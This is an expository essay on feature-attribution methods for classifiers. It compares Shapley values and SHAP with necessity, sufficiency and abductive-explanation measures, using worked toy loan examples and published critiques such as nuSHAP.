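The three-feature lender is a good test because it has the same rule as their own toy classifier. Income has a β of 3/4 and a Shapley value of 11/24. Subtracting the average output of 3/8 from β gives 3/8, or 9/24, which is below the Shapley value. Collateral has a β of 1/2, and the same subtraction gives 1/8, which is above its Shapley value of 1/12. Subtracting the average output therefore brings β closer to the Shapley value, but the result can be too low or too high.

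The part of β left after the subtraction is the feature's contribution at t = 0, when we know nothing else about the applicant. It equals the Shapley value if the feature adds the same amount whatever else we fix, as in a linear score with independent features. In real decisions, the amount usually depends on what else we fix. For example, collateral adds 1/4 to the applicant's chances once we know she has an income, but nothing once we know she has a guarantor.

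With only two features, we can see exactly how much of a Shapley value comes from β. Mothilal and colleagues give another example, a model that outputs 1 if 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5. Both features lie between 0 and 1, and both equal 1 in the instance. Suppose all values are equally likely and the features are independent. The table uses the but-for version of α, which is the share of changes to one feature alone that would alter the decision.

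| Measure | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1/2 | 1/9 |
| β minus the average output of 1/36 | 17/36 | 1/12 |
| But-for α | 8/9 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 49/72 | 7/24 |

Each Shapley value is the average of the values in the two rows above it. In any model with two features and a 0/1 decision, a Shapley value gives equal weight to the gain in sufficiency and to but-for necessity. With more features, these two terms each have a weight of 1/n, and the remaining weight goes to coalitions that neither α nor β describes. Mothilal and colleagues are right that a user needs to know both necessity and sufficiency, but SHAP doesn't measure sufficiency alone.

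### A scale from sufficiency to necessity

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, measure the two properties separately for a set of features and then combine them. With f(x) as the output for the instance and v as the usual value function, they define

Δsuf(S) = | f(x) − v(S) |

Δnec(S) = | v(N∖S) − v(∅) |

The definitions allow other measures of distance, but the absolute difference is the simplest. A small Δsuf means that S is close to sufficient, because fixing it keeps the output near its actual value. A small Δnec means that S is close to necessary, because without it the other features are uninformative and the average output returns to about what it was when we knew nothing.

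This differs from but-for necessity because it depends on how much the remaining features still reveal. The lender requires an income, yet the income's Δnec is 1/8, not 0. If we fix both securities and redraw the income, the average output is 1/2, still above the starting 3/8.

The combined measure is a weighted sum, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

Δuni(S) = λ Δsuf(S) + (1 − λ) Δnec(S)

Bharti and colleagues look for the set with the lowest Δuni among those with at most a chosen number of features. Δuni measures only sufficiency at λ = 1 and only necessity at λ = 0. For any λ in between, if Δuni is ε, then Δsuf is at most ε/λ and Δnec is at most ε/(1 − λ), so a low Δuni guarantees some sufficiency and some necessity.

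| Set of features | Δsuf | Δnec | Δuni at λ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-feature lender: income | 1/4 | 1/8 | 3/16 |
| Three-feature lender: collateral | 1/2 | 5/8 | 9/16 |
| Three-feature lender: income and collateral | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Three-feature lender: both securities | 1/2 | 3/8 | 7/16 |
| Lenient lender: collateral | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Strict lender: collateral | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

The separate measures perfectly distinguish the lenient lender from the strict one, but mixing them equally hides the difference again. The most useful part of this approach is therefore being able to vary λ and see whether the best set changes.

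The paper also proves a graded counterpart to the theorem that every abductive explanation shares a feature with every contrastive one. Suppose one set has a Δsuf of at most ε, another has a Δnec of at most ε, and ε is less than half the distance between f(x) and v(∅). Then the two sets must overlap, provided that at least one of them keeps its property when we add more features. Suppose the sufficient set keeps its property and the sets do not overlap. The features outside the necessary set then include the whole sufficient set, so fixing them brings the average output within ε of f(x). Fixing them also leaves the average output within ε of v(∅), because the necessary set is missing. This is a contradiction, because f(x) and v(∅) are more than 2ε apart.

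Bharti and colleagues connect their scale to Shapley values through a game with only two players, the set S and the set of all other features. A coalition's worth is minus the distance between f(x) and the average output when we fix that coalition's features. They show that the Shapley value of S in this game is at least

| f(x) − v(∅) | − Δuni(S)

so a set with a low Δuni has a high Shapley value. The theorem as printed places no restriction on λ, but the proof works only for λ = 1/2, and the strict lender is a counterexample for smaller weights. Collateral has a two-player Shapley value of 1/2 there. At λ = 0 its Δuni is 0, so the formula would require a Shapley value of at least 1.

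This two-player value also differs from the ordinary Shapley value that SHAP reports. For the three-feature lender's income, the bound is 5/8 − 3/16 = 7/16, and the two-player value is also 7/16. The ordinary Shapley value is slightly higher, at 11/24, because it treats collateral and the guarantor as separate players. The result is best read as support for equal weights, since a two-player Shapley value also gives equal weight to arriving first and arriving last.

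### Counting changes in counterfactual examples

Counterfactual examples can also be used to score features. Mothilal and colleagues, among others, generate several counterfactual examples for an instance and score each feature by how often it changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a version of this score equals a version of SHAP.

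The Shapley values and the counts both need adjusting before they can be compared. Counterfactual SHAP, from earlier work by Albini and others, uses counterfactual examples as the reference distribution, so it compares an input only with inputs that get a different decision. Albini and colleagues now also use it to explain the decision instead of the score, which makes its credits add up to 1 for an instance with decision 1. To make the counts add up to 1 as well, they divide one point equally among the features that each counterfactual example changes. Each feature gets 1/c if the example changes c features, and its final score is the average over all examples.

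The theorem requires every counterfactual example to be maximally sparse, meaning that restoring any of its changed features to the instance's values, alone or in combination, brings back the original decision. Under this condition, each feature's normalised count equals its score from the adjusted form of SHAP.

The proof takes one counterfactual example at a time as the baseline. A feature that the example leaves unchanged has the same value in the example and the original input, so it is a null player and gets no credit. Restoring any changed feature brings back the decision, so all the changed features are symmetric and share the credit equally. By efficiency, the credits add up to 1, so each of the c changed features gets 1/c. Averaging over the examples gives the result.

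The three-feature lender's applicant has two maximally sparse counterfactual examples. One removes her income and the other removes both securities. The first gives income a full point, and the second gives each security half a point. If we count each example once, the average is 1/2 for income and 1/4 for each security. The sets of changed features are her two contrastive explanations, which is always the case for maximally sparse examples when every feature has only two values. The normalised count is then closely related to responsibility. Each contrastive explanation with c members gives each of them a score of 1/c. A feature's responsibility is its highest score, while its normalised count is its average score over all the explanations, with zero for those it doesn't belong to.

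That average depends on which examples a program generates. If nine out of ten examples remove the securities, income gets 1/10 and each security gets 9/20, even though income is the only feature that can change the decision on its own. The theorem still holds, because the same examples are the reference distribution for SHAP. So agreement between the two methods is not evidence that either has found the most necessary feature.

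Without maximal sparsity, the methods usually disagree. If all five kinds of refused applicant serve as counterfactual examples equally often, the normalised count is 7/15 for income and 4/15 for each security. The adjusted form of SHAP gives 11/15 and 2/15. Multiplying these SHAP values by 5/8, the share of applicants whom the lender refuses, gives the ordinary Shapley values, 11/24 and 1/12. The approved applicants in the reference distribution contribute nothing here, so ordinary SHAP on the decision already compares this applicant with counterfactual examples and scales the result by how common those examples are.

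Albini and colleagues use another example to show what the counts leave out. The decision is x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)), and two more features, x5 and x6, don't affect it. All six features equal 1 in the instance. In a counterfactual example, the first five are changed to 0.

| Feature | Normalised count | Adjusted SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1/5 | 7/12 |
| x2 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| x3 | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| x4 | 1/5 | 1/12 |
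| x5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| x6 | 0 | 0 |

The count gives x5 as much credit as x1, although the model ignores x5. A program might change such a feature only to make the counterfactual example look more realistic. SHAP gives x5 nothing and gives x1 the most. The paper says x1 has a high value because restoring it alone would undo the counterfactual. This is wrong, because x2, x3 and x4 would still be 0. x1 differs from the other features because the original decision can't be restored without it.

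Maximal sparsity removes x5 from the counts, but it doesn't restore the other distinctions. The maximally sparse examples change {x1}, {x2, x3} or {x2, x4}. (The paper instead lists {x1, x2} and {x1, x3, x4}, which are the abductive explanations.) If we count each example once, x1 and x2 both get 1/3, even though changing x1 alone would alter the decision and changing x2 alone would not. By the theorem, SHAP with these examples as references also gives 1/3 to both, because it has lost the detail that made it more informative than the counts.

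Maximal sparsity is sufficient for the equivalence but not necessary. For a single counterfactual example, Albini and colleagues give an exact condition, which in practice means that all the changed features must have equal SHAP values. The strict lender meets this condition when the counterfactual example removes both collateral and the guarantor. Removing one would have been enough, so the example isn't maximally sparse, but both methods still give 1/2 to each feature.

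### When the rankings must agree

Many users look only at the order of the features, which is more stable than the Shapley values themselves. The main results about this order come from research on voting power, where game theorists compare players by their usefulness to a coalition. In a game where every coalition either wins or loses, player i is at least as desirable as player j if replacing j with i never turns a winning coalition into a losing one. Freixas (2011), in *Ordinal equivalence of power indices*, calls a game complete if we can compare every pair of players this way.

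The Shapley and Banzhaf values rank the players identically in any complete game. Every weighted voting game is complete. So is any classifier that adds up points for yes-or-no features and applies a threshold, if we compare the instance with one fixed baseline. *On the ordinal equivalence of the Johnston, Banzhaf and Shapley power indices* (Freixas, Marciniak and Pons, 2012) extends this agreement to a larger class of games and to the Johnston index.

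The same idea applies to games whose payoffs are averages. Béal, Rémila and Solal (2017) describe the corresponding axiom: if a player's marginal contributions are at least as large as another's, its payoff must be at least as high. Shapley values satisfy it. If one feature adds at least as much as another to every coalition that contains neither, it also scores at least as high on the measures at the ends of the scale. Its β is at least as high because it adds at least as much alone, and its COUNTER score is at least as high because removing it lowers the payoff at least as much when all the other features are present. Ties are still possible. For our applicant, collateral and a feature the classifier ignores both have a COUNTER score of 0, although collateral has the higher Shapley value.

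Counting minimal sets offers no such guarantee. Freixas notes that two power indices based on counts of minimal winning coalitions can rank a more desirable player below a less desirable one. (The example in the slides, with weights of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4, does not actually produce this reversal.) Counts of counterfactual examples have the same problem. Suppose a lender awards 3 points for a steady income, 2 for collateral and 1 for each of three references, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. An applicant has all five features. The smallest changes that would lead to refusal are removing

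- income and collateral
- income and any two references, which can happen in three ways
- collateral and all three references.

Collateral appears in two of these five sets and each reference appears in three. The normalised count is 0.15 for collateral and about 0.18 for each reference, although a reference can never help an application more than collateral can. If the baseline is the applicant who has nothing, the Shapley values are in the sensible order, with 1/5 for collateral and 7/60 for each reference. By Albini and colleagues' theorem, SHAP reverses this order if we use the five counterfactual examples as the reference distribution, so changing that distribution is enough to reverse a SHAP ranking.

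Necessity and sufficiency can also rank features differently. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests explanations in which language models cite three features behind a decision. The features most likely to change the decision when altered are not always the ones most likely to preserve it when kept.

Such a conflict arises for our three-feature lender in the earlier case where 90% of applicants have a steady income, half have each form of security, and the three features are independent.

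| Measure | Steady income | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| COUNTER score | 0.10 | 0 |
| Responsibility | 1 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value | 0.092 | 0.117 |

The Shapley value now ranks collateral above income, as the RESP score did. Neither feature adds more than the other in every coalition, so the agreement results do not apply. If we know nothing else about the applicant, learning that she has collateral is more informative than learning that she has an income, because most people have one. If we already know that she has a guarantor, collateral adds nothing, but income still adds 0.1. The Shapley ranking is reasonable for someone who wants to know what distinguishes this applicant from others, but it would mislead an applicant who wants to know which feature she needs to keep.

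## The objection that Shapley values credit irrelevant features

When the three-feature lender refuses an applicant who has both securities but no steady income, both securities are irrelevant to the refusal. Yet with all inputs equally likely and approval coded as 1, each security gets a small but nonzero Shapley value of +1/24, while the missing income gets −11/24.

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé regard giving credit to irrelevant features as a basic flaw in SHAP. The objection began when Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, checked the SHAP program's estimates against exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked the features in the same order. They then compared the exact values with abductive explanations and found that these conflicted as well.

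### The argument and a two-feature example

The argument runs as follows.

1. A feature that belongs to no abductive explanation has no bearing on the prediction.
2. A measure of importance should therefore be zero for exactly these features.
3. Exact Shapley values can be zero for relevant features and far from zero for irrelevant ones.
4. So Shapley values mislead people about which features matter.

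Two facts support the claim that irrelevant features have no bearing on the prediction. First, if we fix the features in any abductive explanation, the prediction stays the same whatever value an irrelevant feature takes. Second, if changing some set of features can alter the prediction, then changing only the relevant ones among them can alter it too (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023, *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*). The smallest adversarial examples (changed inputs that receive a different prediction) therefore never change an irrelevant feature.

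The simplest case where Shapley values break the rule comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. A model has two features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 if x2 = 0 and 3/2 if x2 = 1. The instance is (1, 1), with output 1. Fixing x1 guarantees this output and fixing x2 doesn't, so {x1} is the only abductive explanation and x2 is irrelevant. With all four inputs equally likely, the average outputs are:

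| Features fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 3/4 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 5/4 |
| both | 1 |

If x1 comes first, it raises the average from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. If it comes second, it lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of −1/4. The two cancel, so the feature that determines the output has a Shapley value of 0. The other feature, x2, contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4.

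The irrelevant feature's Shapley value can be as large as we like. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) write the two outputs for x1 = 0 as 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, where α is any nonzero number (1/4 in the example above). The Shapley values are then 0 for x1 and α for x2. We can therefore multiply the credit for x2 by a hundred by changing the model's outputs where x1 = 0, without changing any output where x1 = 1.

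Computing Shapley values against a baseline input doesn't reliably fix the problem. With (0, 0) as the baseline, x1 gets 1/2 and x2 gets 1. With (0, 1), which matches the instance on x2, x1 gets −1/2 and x2 gets 0. Huang and Marques-Silva report that the rule failed even more often with baselines in their initial experiments, but they give no figures.

### Classes, yes-or-no decisions and continuous outputs

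*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a version with several classes. A college uses a model to predict how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For other students, it predicts none if they study humanities or sciences. If they study arts, it predicts seven for those from urban households and four for those from non-urban ones. The model predicts one activity for an urban honours student in the sciences, and only her honours status matters to this prediction, since all honours students get the same one. Yet her Shapley values are 0 for honours status, 1/12 for the urban household and −1/2 for her field.

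If we change the predictions of four and seven to two and three, honours status moves from last place to first. The Shapley values become 5/18, 1/36 and −2/9. The predictions for honours students haven't changed, and the model still never predicts one activity for anybody else.

Both this example and the two-feature model depend on the size of the outputs. Suppose we record only whether the output matches the instance's, with 1 for "same" and 0 for "different". In both models, the relevant feature then gets 1/2 and the others get 0. In general, a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself can't score zero under this coding. Fixing that feature brings the average output to 1 whatever else we have fixed, so doing so never lowers the average, and raises it when we fix that feature first.

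Létoffé and colleagues tested this recoding on six small decision trees from the earlier work, with 112 instances in all. The SHAP program gave an irrelevant feature a larger absolute score than a relevant one in 43 instances before the recoding and in none after it.

When the classes are only names, such as animal species, averaging their numerical labels makes no sense, and examples that depend on such averages show only that we shouldn't average the labels. But the numbers of activities are real quantities, as are the outputs of a regression model. Recoding them as "same" or "different" would discard information that a user may want.

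Examples with yes-or-no decisions are harder to dismiss because the choice of labels can't explain the result. The *Inadequacy* paper includes the Boolean rule (x1 AND x2) OR (NOT x1 AND x3). A bank might use this rule to judge existing customers by their repayment record and new ones by their deposit. It would refuse an existing customer with a bad record and a large deposit. The deposit is irrelevant to this decision, but with all inputs equally likely, its Shapley value is 1/8, compared with −1/4 for being an existing customer and −3/8 for the bad record.

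Shapley values can also rank features in the wrong order in larger Boolean examples. A 2023 version of *Explainability is Not a Game* gives a four-feature decision tree in which the feature with the largest absolute Shapley value is irrelevant. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Boolean functions with this property exist for every number of features from four upwards.

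*Explainability is Not a Game* examines every non-constant Boolean function of four variables to see how common the problems are. More than 99% of these functions show at least one of the problems it lists. None shows the complete reversal in the college example, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

Huang and Marques-Silva also counted the inputs for which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in two published decision trees. This happened for 151 of the 768 possible inputs to a medical tree with nine features, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs to a tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe. In five decision diagrams they built from public data sets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. Both trees and four of the five diagrams have only two classes, so numerical labels can't explain most of these cases. But the calculations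 treat all inputs as equally likely, so the rates for real patients could be higher or lower.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, answer the suspicion that the problem arises only in models whose output jumps. They construct a regression model on two real-valued features that is Lipschitz-continuous, meaning that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. The instance is again (1, 1), and the output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. They designed the formula so that the averages reproduce the original pattern. With their stated setting, the averages are exactly 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so x1 again gets 0 and x2 gets 1/4. (The paper gives the second value as 1/2, which belongs to a different example.)

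In the continuous model, though, x2 affects the output unless x1 is exactly 1. At x1 = 0.99, raising x2 from 1 to 2 lowers the output from 0.99 to 0.92. A tiny measurement error could therefore change which features are listed as relevant, if we count such small changes in the output.

### Whether an irrelevant feature has any bearing

An obvious reply is that Shapley values and abductive explanations measure different things. Some readers seem to have made this reply, because Huang and Marques-Silva list it among the possible criticisms of their work. They answer that they would be mystified if the scores in their examples had a meaning that did not mislead people. The fuller reply below is a reconstruction, not the published position of a particular critic.

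In the two-feature model, x2 affects the average output. If we don't know x1, learning that x2 = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. The Shapley value of x2 averages this increase with the increase when we already know x1, which is zero. An abductive explanation includes only features that help guarantee an output of 1, which x2 can't do even though it affects the average.

The word "irrelevant" also assumes a particular contrast, between an output of 1 and *any other output*. *Explainability is Not a Game* acknowledges that a student's household and field of study decide which other number the model would predict, but sets this aside because the aim is to explain the prediction of one activity. A student might instead ask why the model predicted one activity and not seven. To get a prediction of seven, she would have to lose her honours status and switch from sciences to arts,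 so her field of study is part of the answer, although it is in no abductive explanation.

A second difficulty concerns evidence against the decision. Our lender never counts a steady income or a security against an applicant, so neither can help to guarantee a refusal. Both are therefore irrelevant to every refusal, and a measure that obeys the rule must give them zero. The applicant with two securities and no income could not learn from such a measure that her securities counted in her favour. Her Shapley values show this, because they are positive for the securities and negative for the missing income.

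In the medical tree that Huang and Marques-Silva use, petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin) are enough to guarantee one of the two classes. One patient without petechiae gets that class anyway, because his age, together with either his rural home or the absence of vomiting, is enough for it. The absence of petechiae is therefore irrelevant, but it gets a Shapley value of −0.143. His age gets 0.357, while his home and the absence of vomiting, which are also relevant, get only 0.045 each. Huang and Marques-Silva consider it misleading that an irrelevant feature gets a larger absolute value than two relevant ones. But the negative sign correctly indicates that the absence of petechiae makes this class less likely on average, and a doctor might want to know that the tree reached its conclusion despite the absence of such a strong sign.

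The demand that irrelevant features get zero importance suits someone who wants to know which features secured a decision, but not everyone. It is stronger than Shapley's null player axiom, which requires zero only for features that add nothing to any coalition. Létoffé and colleagues also define "misleading" scores as those that break the relevance rule, so the scores in the examples are misleading by definition. Whether they mislead actual readers depends on what readers take them to mean.

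This reply works for irrelevant features with nonzero scores, but it is much weaker for relevant features that score zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The converse is false, because x1 has a contribution of 0 in the two-feature model, yet changing x1 alone moves the output from 1 to 3/2.

The problem also arises when labels are yes or no rather than numerical. For another patient in the medical tree, the zone where the patient lives belongs to one of four abductive explanations but has a Shapley value of 0, while two irrelevant features have tiny nonzero values. I would not put much weight on differences of 0.0004, but the zero is exact enough to show that a relevant feature can get no credit.

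### Several meanings of "no importance"

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) describes four senses in which a feature can have no importance. In the functional sense, the model's output doesn't depend on the feature, either for all inputs or for those near a given input. In the statistical sense, the feature carries no information about the outcome, either alone or given all the other features. In the risk-based sense, the best available predictions are no worse without the feature. In the causal sense, setting the feature to different values never changes the distribution of outcomes.

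The table applies these senses to the two-feature model, with the model's output as the outcome and all inputs equally likely.

| Sense of "no importance" | True of x1? | True of x2? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing it alone at (1, 1) leaves the output the same | no | yes |
| It belongs to no abductive explanation | no | yes |
| The output never depends on it, for any input | no | no |
| It carries no information about the output | no | no |
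| It carries no information once we know the other feature | no | no |
| Predictions of the output are as good without it | no | no |
| Setting it never changes the distribution of outputs | no | no |
| Its Shapley value is 0 | yes | no |

By these tests, x2 is unimportant only for this particular instance. x1 is important in every sense, and only its Shapley value suggests otherwise.

Raskutti and colleagues explain why a Shapley value of 0 is poor evidence that a feature is irrelevant. The null player axiom gives a value of 0 to any feature that contributes nothing, but a feature with a value of 0 may still contribute, because positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for x1. Raskutti and colleagues make this point about causal Shapley values, which use interventions to define the payoffs, and don't claim that cancellation is common in practice.

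Shapley values can also be nonzero for a feature that a user could safely drop. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X1 influences X2, X2 influences X3, and X3 influences the outcome. Once we know X3, X1 doesn't improve the prediction, but it still gets credit because it improves the prediction in coalitions without X3.

A recent method, MinShap, replaces the average contribution with the smallest contribution. Its designers intended it for predictive accuracy, but we can apply the formula to the lender's approved applicant, who has all three features. Income gets 3/8, and collateral gets 0 because it adds nothing once we know about the guarantor. Marques-Silva and his co-authors would reject this zero because collateral belongs to an abductive explanation. A single score therefore can't satisfy everyone who wants zero to mean "unimportant".

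### A value function based on guarantees

Marques-Silva and colleagues no longer argue for abandoning Shapley values, as their early papers seemed to. They now blame the value function and keep Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva still held this position in July 2026, when he gave an invited talk titled *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* and subtitled "From SHAP to nuSHAP" (Marques-Silva, 2026).

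The new value function, which Létoffé and colleagues set out in 2024, replaces the average output with a test for a guarantee:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise

In the two-feature model, every set that contains x1 is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 1 and x2 gets 0. For the lender's approved applicant, the sets worth 1 are those with income and at least one security. The Shapley values are 2/3 for income and 1/6 for each security, the same as in the earlier comparison with an applicant who has nothing.

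These scores obey the relevance rule. Fixing more features never undoes a guarantee, so no contribution is negative and contributions cannot cancel out. A relevant feature gets credit because adding it to the other features in an abductive explanation completes the guarantee. Any feature that completes a guarantee belongs to some abductive explanation, so an irrelevant feature gets no credit.

The new scores don't require numerical classes, because they are based only on whether the prediction stays the same. They also don't depend on how common each input is. When 90% of applicants have a steady income, the usual Shapley values rank the approved applicant's collateral above her income, but the new scores remain 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

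The drawback of ignoring frequencies is that a set of features making approval 99% certain gets no credit, and a single input that no applicant will ever submit is enough to break a guarantee. The scores also omit evidence against a decision, as the relevance rule requires, so the refused applicant with two securities would see a score of 1 for her missing income and 0 for everything else.

The new value function doesn't separate necessity from sufficiency either. Létoffé and colleagues prove that the Shapley values stay the same if a set of features is instead worth 1 when changing those features can alter the prediction. The two games are duals, so the features still get the same scores under the lenient lender as under the strict one.

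The new values are also harder to compute exactly for certain restricted logical circuits. Computing them is NP-hard, while fast algorithms exist for the usual Shapley values. If we have the classifier's full truth table, computing either takes time polynomial in the size of the table.

### How far nuSHAP and SHAP disagree

The program nuSHAP estimates the new scores by sampling orders of features. For complex models, it can't check every possible input, so it looks for counterexamples in a sample, such as the training data. S then "guarantees" the prediction only in the sense that no input in the sample has the same values on S but a different prediction. This test is weak when the data are sparse. If nobody else in the sample has exactly the applicant's income, her income counts as guaranteeing the decision, regardless of how the model uses it.

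Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with SHAP on ten tabular data sets, with 50 instances each, and on 20 MNIST images of handwritten digits. They gave nuSHAP the same samples as SHAP. They compared the feature rankings using rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with nothing in common. They set the measure to cover the top five features and give most weight to the top three.

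The table shows the mean overlaps. It has two figures where the result depended on whether the researchers ranked SHAP's scores by signed or absolute value.

| Classifier | Mean overlap by data set |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | iris 0.84; mux6 0.69 and 0.70 |
| Logistic regression | corral 0.50 and 0.53; adult 0.31 and 0.37 |
| Nearest neighbours | spambase 0.41 and 0.42; connect-4 0.19 and 0.21; spectf 0.19 and 0.20 |
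| Boosted trees | dna 0.17 and 0.43; clean1 0.12 and 0.17; coil 0.05 and 0.08 |
| Convolutional neural network | MNIST 0.0 |

The researchers conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two programs' results. That is a fair description of MNIST and coil, but not of iris or mux6. Agreement also varied widely within data sets. Every tabular data set had at least one instance with an overlap of 0.69 or more, and most also had at least one with an overlap close to 0.

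Part of the variation comes from the number of features. With these settings, two random rankings of n features would overlap by roughly 2/n. That is about a half for the four features of iris, so 0.84 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, it is almost zero. The zero for MNIST is also a strict score, because two programs that pick out neighbouring pixels in the same stroke of a digit don't count as agreeing.

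The comparison shows that the choice of value function often matters a great deal in practice. It can't show that SHAP is at fault, because it judges SHAP only against nuSHAP's ranking, which depends on the sample. Létoffé and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. Reassessment seems justified where researchers treated a score of zero as proof that a feature has no influence, or a high score as proof that a decision depended on it. Researchers who used SHAP only to describe average effects on a model's output made neither mistake.

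nuSHAP was faster than SHAP on MNIST, averaging 49 seconds per image compared with 281. It was slower on the smallest data sets, where it took about 1.5 seconds and SHAP took a tenth of a second or less.

### Adding up the abductive explanations

A more direct way to follow the relevance rule is to list all the abductive explanations and score each feature based on the ones it appears in. Huang and Marques-Silva proposed such a measure in their first paper on the subject, and warned that it would be hard to compute for complex models. Other researchers have since adapted indices of voting power for the same purpose.

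Two simple scores illustrate the approach. The first is the share of abductive explanations that contain the feature. The second splits one point equally among the features in each explanation, then averages each feature's share over all the explanations. The table compares both scores with the guarantee-based Shapley values for two approved applicants. One applicant has all three features at our usual lender. The other has all five features at the lender who requires 4 points and awards 3 for income, 2 for collateral and 1 for each of three references.

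| Score | Usual lender: income / each security | Points lender: income / collateral / each reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of explanations | 1 / 0.50 | 0.57 / 0.57 / 0.43 |
| Equal division | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.29 / 0.21 / 0.17 |
| Guarantee-based Shapley value | 0.67 / 0.17 | 0.45 / 0.20 / 0.12 |

At the points lender, income and collateral each appear in four of the seven abductive explanations, so the share of explanations ranks them equally. Yet income is worth more points and can replace collateral in any successful application. The reverse isn't true, because income and one reference are enough for a loan but collateral and one reference are not. Equal division and the Shapley value both rank income above collateral.

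All three scores are zero for exactly the irrelevant features, so choosing between them requires a reason beyond the relevance rule, such as Shapley's other axioms.

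## Objections to the axioms, the averaging and the use by people

When a team divides its earnings, whatever one member takes is lost to the others, so the shares have to add up to the total. But one feature's necessity doesn't reduce another's. At the strict lender, collateral and a guarantor are each fully necessary, yet each gets only half the credit because there is one approval to divide.

### What additivity is for

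In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object most to additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. They see little meaning in adding two games, and quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

Additivity works well for some models. If the output is a weighted sum of independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is

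βⱼ · (xⱼ − E[Xⱼ])

which is the feature's weight times its distance from the average. Kumar and colleagues show that, without additivity, a rule could give the same credit to every feature that makes any difference and still satisfy the other axioms.

The Shapley values are just as uninformative for a product of independent features that each average 0. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is 0, so only the full set of features has a nonzero payoff, and they share it equally. For example, if two features equal 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each gets 50. But adding 1 to the first feature doubles the output, while adding 1 to the second raises it by only 1%.

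The equal split does make sense as an answer to why the output is 100 rather than 0, since replacing either factor with its average makes the output 0. Kumar and colleagues direct the objection at people who use the values to judge which change would affect the output most.

Additivity also makes marginal Shapley values equal an average over single baselines. If a model averages the scores of many decision trees, additivity makes each feature's credit the average of its credits in the trees. This second benefit disappears when a lender applies a threshold to the average score, because the decision is no longer a sum of separate decisions. Young derived the same formula from marginality, so critics of additivity have to reject marginality too. Additivity is therefore less arbitrary than Kumar and colleagues suggest, but it doesn't make a Shapley value a measure of what would happen if a feature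 changed.

### SHAP weights and refused loans

SHAP can give weight to a feature that affects a classifier's score but never its decision. The best reply to this objection is to apply SHAP to the decision instead of the score, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues do in most of their comparisons. They compare the resulting SHAP weights with contrastive explanations in which each feature can change only to one preset value, such as the average.

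In three of the toy rules, all three features equal 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline. Under each of these rules, the Shapley values are 1/2 each for A1 and A2, and 0 for A3.

| The decision is positive if | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|
| A1 or A2 is 1 | {A1, A2} |
| A1 and A2 are both 1 | {A1} and {A2} |
| all three are 1, or A3 is 0 and exactly one of A1 and A2 is 1 | {A1}, {A2} and {A3} |

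The first two rules are those of the lenient and strict lenders, with an unused third feature. Under the third rule, changing A3 alone would reverse the decision, although its Shapley value is 0. Adding A3 last makes a negative decision positive, but adding it second makes a positive decision negative, and these contributions cancel out. This can't happen with our three-feature lender, because having a feature never hurts an applicant there and so no contribution is negative. Any feature that could reverse an approval on its own therefore has a positive Shapley value when the baseline applicant lacks it.

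The pattern seen with the lenient and strict lenders can also occur with real loans. Fernández-Loría and colleagues took data on 71,938 loans from the peer lending platform Lending Club and trained a logistic regression to predict default from twelve features. They simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted probability of default above 23%. For one refused applicant, they let only the loan amount and income vary. SHAP gave each a weight of 0.5, and changing either to the average would have secured the loan. When they lowered the threshold by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes, but the weights were still 0.5 each.

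With all twelve features, the loan amount had the largest weight for all four refused applicants in the comparison. Two of them had the same most important features according to SHAP, but one had six contrastive explanations and the other had fifteen. The only explanation they shared was that the loan was too large.

These contrastive explanations depend heavily on the preset values. The researchers also replaced each feature with the value they would expect for a similar, approved applicant. The loan amount then no longer appeared in any of the four applicants' explanations, and low income alone was enough to explain each refusal.

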